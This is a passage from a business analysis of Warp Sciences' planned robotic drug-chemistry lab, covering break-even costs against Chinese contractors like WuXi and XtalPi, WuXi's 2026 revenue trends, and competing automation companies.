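| Compounds attempted | 1,000 (A) | 6,667 |
| Compounds delivered | 800 | 4,667 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $5,833,000 |
| Cost per delivered compound | $1,250 | $1,250 |

The overseas costs add up to $100,000 per chemist, the upper limit of the 2015 Chinese rate. The US lab's labor costs $250,000 per person, including benefits. Its robots and instruments cost $6 million, written off over five years, plus $300,000 a year for maintenance. The 70% success rate is the midpoint of the range estimated earlier for purified compounds.

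The US lab matches the overseas price when it attempts N compounds a year, where:

(4,500,000 + 200 × N) ÷ (0.7 × N) = 1,250

This gives N = 6,667. An overseas contractor would need about 58 chemists to deliver that many compounds. Each of the eight US employees would therefore have to produce as much as about seven overseas chemists, and the lab would still make no profit.

The calculation covers one working laboratory and leaves out the cost of developing it. If Warp spent $20 million a year on training robots and AI models, and had to recover that from the 4,667 compounds, each would cost almost $4,300 more. Warp would need to spread the research cost over many laboratories or earn money from its models another way.

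### What moves the break-even point

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Attempts per year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 6,667 |
| Success rate is 80% | 5,625 |
| Success rate is 60% | 8,182 |
| Lab needs 4 people | 5,185 |
| Lab needs 16 people | 9,630 |
| Equipment costs twice as much | 8,889 |
| Price to match is $2,000 | 3,750 |
| Price to match is $1,000 | 9,000 |
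| Price to match is $800 | 12,500 |

For each extra employee, the lab has to attempt about 370 more compounds a year, so a lab that hires a person to watch every robot soon loses most of the benefit of automation. Failed reactions also take up chemists' time, so staffing needs depend partly on the success rate. With 16 people and a 60% success rate, the lab would have to attempt 11,818 compounds a year.

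The $1,000 row is roughly the Indian price, if the 20% discount that Boston Consulting Group found applies to analogs. Clients that leave China for political reasons can go to India, so Warp may have to match Indian prices to win them. However, Frost & Sullivan put yearly voluntary staff turnover in India's life sciences industry at 25% to 30%, compared with a world average of 13.2% in 2019. A client with ten Indian chemists could lose two or three of them in a year, along with what they knew about its molecules.

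The price to match also depends on how hard the compounds are to make. Robots do best with common reactions and dissolved building blocks, but the compounds made this way are already cheap. At $200 of materials per attempt and an 80% success rate, the US lab would spend $250 per delivered compound on materials alone, more than Chemspace's full price. Compounds that sell for $2,000 leave much more room for other costs, but they take several steps, and robots fail more often on long routes. Warp's best market is probably in between, where a client wants a few hundred analogs of an unusual core that a chemist has to make only once.

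Idle time can raise the cost per compound as much as failed chemistry. If the lab could attempt at most 10,000 compounds a year, each delivered compound would cost about $930 at full capacity, $1,571 at half capacity and $2,857 at a quarter, which is nearly the price of the Tennessee synthesis. For this reason, Frost & Sullivan list excess capacity among the main risks for contractors.

Unlike a lab with FTE contracts, a lab that charges per compound bears the cost of idle time itself, and it can't easily send a half-used robot to another company. Warp could still match the overseas price at a loss before its costs fell to that level. If it attempted 5,000 compounds a year and charged $1,250 for each one delivered, it would lose about $1.1 million annually, a small sum for a company that has just raised $215 million. Low prices in Warp's first years would therefore be weak evidence that its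 costs were low.

### Running around the clock

A robot running all 168 hours of the week could do about four times as much work as one running only during a normal 40-hour staffed shift. The extra output would lower the cost of equipment and rent per compound. But the extra compounds also have to get through every later stage, and the slowest stage limits how many the laboratory delivers.

Suppose the robots run around the clock and make 30 crude compounds a day, each needing three purifications, two for intermediates and one for the final product. At 18 minutes per purification, the standard time in the Leiden trial, one instrument needs 54 minutes per compound. It can purify about nine compounds in an eight-hour shift, so the queue grows by about 21 every day. Even running around the clock, it can purify only about 27 a day, so the lab needs a second instrument.

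Testing causes a different delay. A compound finished at 3 a.m. on a Sunday probably won't reach a biologist before Monday, and the usual tests take another week or two. The client then has to review the results and choose the next analogs, and until that's done the robots can work only for other clients.

The lab therefore needs many projects at once. A program that makes 1,000 compounds over two years orders 500 a year, so the lab would need about 13 such programs to reach 6,667 attempts a year, or 19 if its robots could attempt only 70% of each program's compounds. Some programs would end without warning when a target proved wrong or a startup ran out of money.

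Faults at night also reduce the gain. Suppose a machine is unattended for 16 hours and stops at a random time on half of all nights. It loses an average of eight hours on those nights, or four hours a day overall, which is about a sixth of its time. Paying someone to stay overnight would recover some of that time but raise labor costs.

### Chinese contractors can automate too

The break-even calculation compares robotic synthesis in the US with manual synthesis in China, but Chinese contractors can buy robots too. One of them, XtalPi, already sells compounds made by a mixture of automated and manual synthesis. It recommends automation for repeating a synthesis and for making gram quantities. It also sells chemists' time and lets clients change the size of their team every month.

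For syntheses with a reliable precedent, the client pays only after the compound arrives, according to XtalPi's *Fee for Service*. XtalPi therefore bears the cost of failure, which suggests it is fairly confident about this kind of work. The offer includes no success rate and doesn't separate the robots' work from the chemists', so it is weak evidence of how well the robots perform.

XtalPi's price is also no lower than WuXi's estimated average. Perhaps its robots haven't yet saved much money, or XtalPi keeps the savings as profit. Compounds that take three to six steps to make may also be harder than WuXi's average order.

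Fluegel and Corvino report that WuXi is introducing AI and automation throughout its business, but they don't say how many machines it uses or what share of its compounds the machines make. They argue that WuXi's strength lies in combining many services, and that it has no lead in any one technology that rivals couldn't overcome. WuXi has been good at adopting other people's inventions, and it could do the same with laboratory robots. In protein manufacturing, for example, it was the first to build commercial capacity around running many small tanks instead of one large one, a method it didn't invent.

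Suppose a Chinese lab used the same robots and materials as the US lab, had the same success rate, and paid half as much for labor and overhead. The same formula gives a rough estimate of its cost at 6,667 attempts: about $930 per delivered compound, compared with $1,250 in the United States.

If both countries used robots, China would keep a clear price advantage, but a much smaller one. If an American chemist costs twice as much as a Chinese one and is equally productive, manual synthesis costs $2,500 per compound in the United States and $1,250 in China. Robots would shrink that difference from $1,250 to about $320. On a program of 1,000 compounds, a client would pay about $320,000 extra to have the work done in the United States, instead of $1.25 million. Many companies would probably accept that difference for reasons other than price.

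WuXi may be able to respond by cutting prices instead of adopting robots. If its discovery chemistry had the same 56% gross margin as its whole chemistry division, its direct cost would be about $800 per compound. WuXi could then cut its average price by more than half before it lost money on each order, not counting general expenses. The example US lab couldn't match $800 even at full capacity. WuXi's real margin on this work may be lower, but later manufacturing contracts could make up for that.

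Chinese officials could lower prices further by increasing subsidies if American labs became serious competitors. In *The Coming Crisis in US Biopharma Research*, Gimenez (2026), a partner at the American venture capital firm 8VC, told a House committee that national and local subsidies had artificially reduced the prices of Chinese CROs. Gimenez gave no figure for the effect on synthesis and acknowledged having no direct experience of working in China's biotech industry. WuXi's early accounts suggest that wages mattered more than subsidies.

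One reason for Chinese contractors to automate slowly is that they charge clients a yearly fee for each full-time chemist, so a robot that replaces five chemists also removes five fees. The contractors would have to switch clients to per-compound prices, as XtalPi has partly done, and find other work for thousands of chemists. Warp has no such business to protect, which could give it a lead of a few years, but probably not a permanent one.

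### What advantage would a US lab keep?

A lab close to its clients could save them time. If samples take four days longer to arrive from Shanghai than from South San Francisco, a team that completes ten rounds a year could wait up to 40 fewer days. The advantage mostly disappears if the contractor also tests the compounds, because only the results have to be sent. WuXi and ChemPartner both offer synthesis and testing together.

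Trust and legal status are harder for a Chinese contractor to copy. XtalPi would still be subject to Chinese law even if it bought a better robot. Clients with federal grants also have a reason to avoid any supplier that the US government may restrict. An Indian or European lab would have most of these advantages over Chinese contractors too.

Warp's AI models would probably be a weaker defense. A model that predicts which reactions will fail could raise the success rate. In the example, raising it from 70% to 80% lowers the break-even point by about 1,000 attempts. But WuXi could train its own models on far more reactions, if its clients allow it.

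Speed may be worth more than any of these. Suppose a biotech company spends $12 million a year, and a faster US lab shortens its 1,000-compound program by two months. The company saves $2 million in running costs, so the US lab would be the cheaper choice as long as it charged less than $2,000 more per compound than a Chinese contractor. This saving depends on the company having been held up by waiting for compounds, rather than for test results or a decision.

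## How have drug companies, investors and competitors responded?

Investors have praised Warp, but no drug company appears to have said publicly that it will buy from Warp. US clients don't seem to be leaving WuXi AppTec in large numbers, since its discovery chemistry revenue apparently grew by about 9% in the first nine months of 2026. At least two competitors already deliver compounds to paying customers, and one of them is much smaller than Warp and based in the same city.

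### Reactions to the launch

The most favorable comments come from Warp's investors. Navin Chaddha, managing partner at Mayfield, wrote in a blog post that a molecular design becomes useful only when scientists can make it, test it and learn from the result. According to Kumar, the post credits the founders with "a clear understanding of customer pain points". Adam Bain of the venture firm 01 Advisors, also an investor, calls the outsourcing of this work a strategic mistake. He and Weil were Twitter executives in the 2010s.

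Chaddha is right about designs, but his praise for the team is weak evidence because an investor who has just bought shares is very unlikely to publish criticism. The investment itself is somewhat better evidence, since Lightspeed and 18 other investors took part, according to Nexithon Technologies. But venture investors don't have to think a company will probably succeed. If success would make their shares worth ten times as much, they make money on average even with a one-in-five chance.

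O'Shei likes Warp's plan to learn from experiments but doubts that the robots can handle such varied chemistry reliably at a competitive cost. O'Shei works in AI and robotics, not drug chemistry, and has no apparent stake in the company. The published trials of robotic synthesis support these doubts, at least for difficult compounds.

No medicinal chemist outside Warp, drug company executive or WuXi representative appears to have commented publicly on the launch, though their opinions would be the most useful. 凤凰网's launch report includes no reply from WuXi. The silence doesn't mean much, because drugmakers seldom discuss their suppliers and WuXi has little reason to publicize a rival with 20 employees.

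### Are US clients leaving WuXi?

WuXi's total sales suggest the opposite. WuXi AppTec reports that its revenue from US customers, excluding businesses it has sold, rose 62% to RMB22.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That was 77% of its revenue. It had RMB76.7 billion of unfilled orders at the end of September, 36% more than a year earlier, according to 张 (2026), *药明康德前三季度收入同比增长38.6%，再度上调全年收入指引至610-619亿元*.

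WuXi's unfilled orders stood at RMB66.4 billion at the end of June, up RMB10.3 billion in three months. It completed RMB16.6 billion of work in that time, so it must have won roughly RMB27 billion in new orders, ignoring cancellations and exchange rates. It was on the Pentagon's list for all three months, although a judge suspended the designation on 7 August.

However, most of this growth came from manufacturing. One customer accounted for more than a tenth of WuXi's revenue in the first half, and in October WuXi AppTec (2026) attributed its results partly to the "greater success of multiple customers' products". Changing manufacturers can take years, so a client whose drug sells well has to order more from its current manufacturer even if it would prefer to leave.

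Discovery chemistry is a better test for Warp. WuXi doesn't publish its discovery chemistry revenue separately, but subtracting the two manufacturing-heavy lines from its chemistry revenue gives an estimate. The 2025 figures for those two lines are calculated backward from their growth rates.

| WuXi chemistry revenue, January to September | 2025 (RMB billion) | 2026 (RMB billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
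| Small-molecule development and manufacturing | 14.2 | 23.6 | 66% |
| Peptides and oligonucleotides | 7.8 | 11.5 | 47% |
| Remainder, probably mostly discovery | 3.9 | 4.3 | 9% |
| Total | 26.0 | 39.4 | 52% |

Discovery chemistry therefore grew, but much more slowly than manufacturing. The number of compounds WuXi AppTec delivered also rose, by about 5%, from the 430,000 it reported a year earlier to more than 450,000 in the 12 months to September 2026.

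WuXi's half-year accounts also show that the chemistry revenue it earns gradually over a contract, rather than on delivery, rose 9% in the first half to RMB2.8 billion. This revenue probably comes largely from FTE contracts.

The Pentagon's listing doesn't seem to have immediately slowed discovery work. By the same method, the remainder grew by about 6% in the first half and roughly 16% in the third quarter, though rounding makes the quarterly figure less certain. WuXi also attributed part of its profit growth to higher volumes and prices for early-stage work, according to 每日经济新闻's *药明康德：第三季度净利润同比增长137%* (2026). A contractor losing many clients would struggle to raise prices. But if prices keep rising, Warp will be able to match them more easily.

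Some American clients could have left without it showing in these figures, because WuXi doesn't break down discovery revenue by country and its total revenue from Chinese customers rose 31% in the first half. But Chinese demand probably couldn't make up for a large loss of American business. If US clients bought 70% of WuXi's discovery chemistry in 2025 and then cut their orders by a fifth, orders from everyone else would have had to grow by 77% for the total to rise 9%.

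Client numbers are less informative. WuXi claimed nearly 6,000 partners in November 2025, when announcing an award from Frost & Sullivan. Its August 2026 release gives no number, and a drop might only reflect the businesses it has sold. The release does report that customers carried out 433 quality audits and 21 information security audits in six months, with no critical findings (WuXi AppTec, 2026). This suggests many clients were still checking WuXi's work, but few separately audited how it protects their data.

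Stock market investors don't seem to expect many customers to leave WuXi. Its Shanghai shares rose by the daily limit of 10% on 4 August, Yicai reports, three days before the judge suspended the Pentagon's designation. The company was then worth about $62 billion, around 70 times as much as Warp. In May it raised about $1 billion by selling bonds that pay no interest but can convert into shares. It planned to spend 90% of the money, more than four times what Warp raised, on expansion.

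### Has any of the work moved?

WuXi has been moving some of its investment abroad. The value of its long-term assets outside China, mainly plants and equipment, rose from RMB7.7 billion to RMB9.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while the value of those in China fell slightly. Pharma Manufacturing's *WuXi AppTec reports record revenue in 2025 despite US-China geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that the Delaware factory was due to start making pills in late 2026 and injectable drugs a year later, and that a site in Singapore is due to begin making active ingredients in 2027. WuXi has also doubled its capacity for oral drugs in Switzerland.

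A client that wants its drug made outside China may therefore be able to stay with WuXi. These expansions are mostly for manufacturing, so they don't help much with analogs.

India is the most obvious alternative to China for analog synthesis. After Congress took up the BIOSECURE Act in 2024, Indian contractors including Syngene and Sai Life Sciences reported more interest from Western drugmakers. But a client can ask for a quote just to have a backup or to bargain with WuXi. There appear to be no public figures on how much discovery chemistry has moved from China to India, Europe or the United States.

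WuXi's US revenue grew in 2025 while its European revenue fell, even though political pressure was strongest in the United States. Manufacturing orders probably explain much of the difference, so these figures are only weak evidence about analogs.

Some companies that might seem natural customers for Warp are also buying from WuXi. Brokers say in research notes that WuXi's biology division is getting laboratory work from AI drug discovery companies, according to 中财网's *药明康德Q3业绩超预期 AI订单加速兑现* (2026), which gives no amount for these orders. The division's revenue rose 12% in the first nine months of 2026, so AI companies may be sending it more work, but they haven't transformed the business.

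### Companies with the same aim

Several companies are trying to automate drug chemistry. The funding figures below cover disclosed rounds only, so some companies may have raised more since.

| Company | Main location | Disclosed funding | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp Sciences | South San Francisco | $215 million (2026) | None named |
| onepot | South San Francisco | $13 million (2025) | Has shipped compounds to customers |
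| Excelsior Sciences | New York | $95 million (2025) | No sales of analogs reported |
| Chemify | Glasgow, Scotland | $43 million (2023) | Works with Dewpoint Therapeutics and others |
| Lila Sciences | Cambridge, Massachusetts | $550 million by late 2025 | Seeks partners in several sciences |
| XtalPi | Shenzhen, China | Listed in Hong Kong | Sells custom compounds |

onepot and XtalPi have the clearest evidence of paying customers. onepot started shipping compounds with about a sixteenth of Warp's money, which suggests that a US company doesn't need hundreds of millions of dollars to open a robotic synthesis service. But onepot offers only a few reactions, and a client whose lead needs other chemistry has to go elsewhere. Warp wants robots that can do a wider range of work, so it may reasonably need more money and time.

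Chemify works more closely with its partners. In GEN's *Chemify to Dream Up and Deliver Drugs for Dewpoint Therapeutics*, the company says Dewpoint hopes to get complicated molecules faster than it could make them by hand. The partnership also lets Chemify show that it can be useful to a drug developer.

Excelsior's political aim is the most similar to Warp's, since it hopes to bring both drug discovery and manufacturing to the United States. Cure's *Chemistry Needs a Reset* (2026) traces the company to a project at Deerfield Management, a healthcare investment firm. Cure belongs to the same group as Deerfield and helped set Excelsior up, so its interview with Excelsior's chief executive is hardly independent. The connection to Deerfield could help Excelsior commercially, because Deerfield invests in many biotech companies and can introduce it to potential partners.

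Warp may have a similar advantage, since its investors Lux Capital and Menlo Ventures also invest in biotech. Orders from companies that share Warp's investors would give it useful work, but they would be weaker evidence of demand than orders from other companies.

Lila has raised more than twice as much as Warp, but it also works on materials and biology. It may compete with Warp more for robotics engineers and AI researchers than for orders for analogs.

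### Drugmakers' own robotic labs

Large drugmakers can also automate the work themselves. AstraZeneca has an automated medicinal chemistry laboratory, the iLab, in Gothenburg, Sweden. Novartis has built a system called MicroCycle that makes small amounts of compounds, purifies them and sends them for testing. Exscientia opened a robotic laboratory near Oxford before its rival Recursion bought the company in 2024.

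Eli Lilly is trying lab automation again after selling most of its San Diego equipment. In January 2026, Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that they would spend up to $1 billion over five years on a joint AI laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. They want to connect AI models to automated experiments that run day and night, which is close to Warp's plan.

None of these drugmakers appears to sell analog synthesis to other companies. Lilly shares prediction models through TuneLab, but biotech companies can use the models without ordering their compounds from Lilly. If a drugmaker started selling synthesis, Warp would have an advantage because it has promised not to develop drugs.

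Large companies also have enough projects to keep robots busy. The example US lab in the previous section would need about 13 programs at once to match overseas prices. A large drugmaker might have that many, while a startup typically has one or two. Warp's most likely regular customers are therefore small biotech companies. Large drugmakers might send it work their own labs can't handle or don't have time for.

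### Why support for reshoring may not bring orders

A drug company can sincerely support reshoring and still renew its contract with WuXi, because executives who talk about bringing work home often mean factories. In 2025 Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca each pledged to invest at least $50 billion in the United States, while the Trump administration was threatening tariffs on imported medicines. A US factory can help a company avoid those tariffs, but the tariffs give it little reason to move analog synthesis, because the contractor mostly sells a service and ships only milligrams of material.

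Changing contractors partway through a project can also cost far more than the compounds do. Suppose a biotech company spends $1 million a month and needs 300 more analogs, which a Chinese contractor would make for $2,000 each, or $600,000 in total. If the change stopped the project for three months, the company would spend $3 million while it waited. It would lose money even if the new contractor made all 300 compounds for free. The company could shorten the delay by using both contractors for a while, but it would have to pay both.

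One company moving its synthesis to the United States also does little for the country's security. If it pays $320,000 more to have 1,000 analogs made there, it bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits from a stronger American industry. The company itself gets better protection for its secrets and a lower risk of interruption. For some companies that is worth the money, but many can wait because the BIOSECURE Act's restrictions may not start until 2028 and may never cover WuXi.

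WuXi also gives clients a reason to stay by offering research and manufacturing together. At a 2026 investor event, its managers emphasized clients that buy both, according to 中金在线's *药明康德将规模能力做到极致，做深客户合作* (2026).

Warp couldn't take on all the clients that want to leave WuXi. The example US lab would deliver 4,667 compounds a year, so replacing WuXi's output would take about 96 such labs.

A company may also support American contractors to get a better price from its Chinese one. If Warp offers analogs at $1,500 each, a client can use the quote to ask WuXi for a discount without giving Warp any work.

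The cheapest way for a client to try Warp is probably to finish its current project in China and send Warp a small order from a new one, perhaps 20 or 30 analogs. If many clients did this, Warp could build a respectable list of customers well before there was any visible effect on WuXi's revenue.
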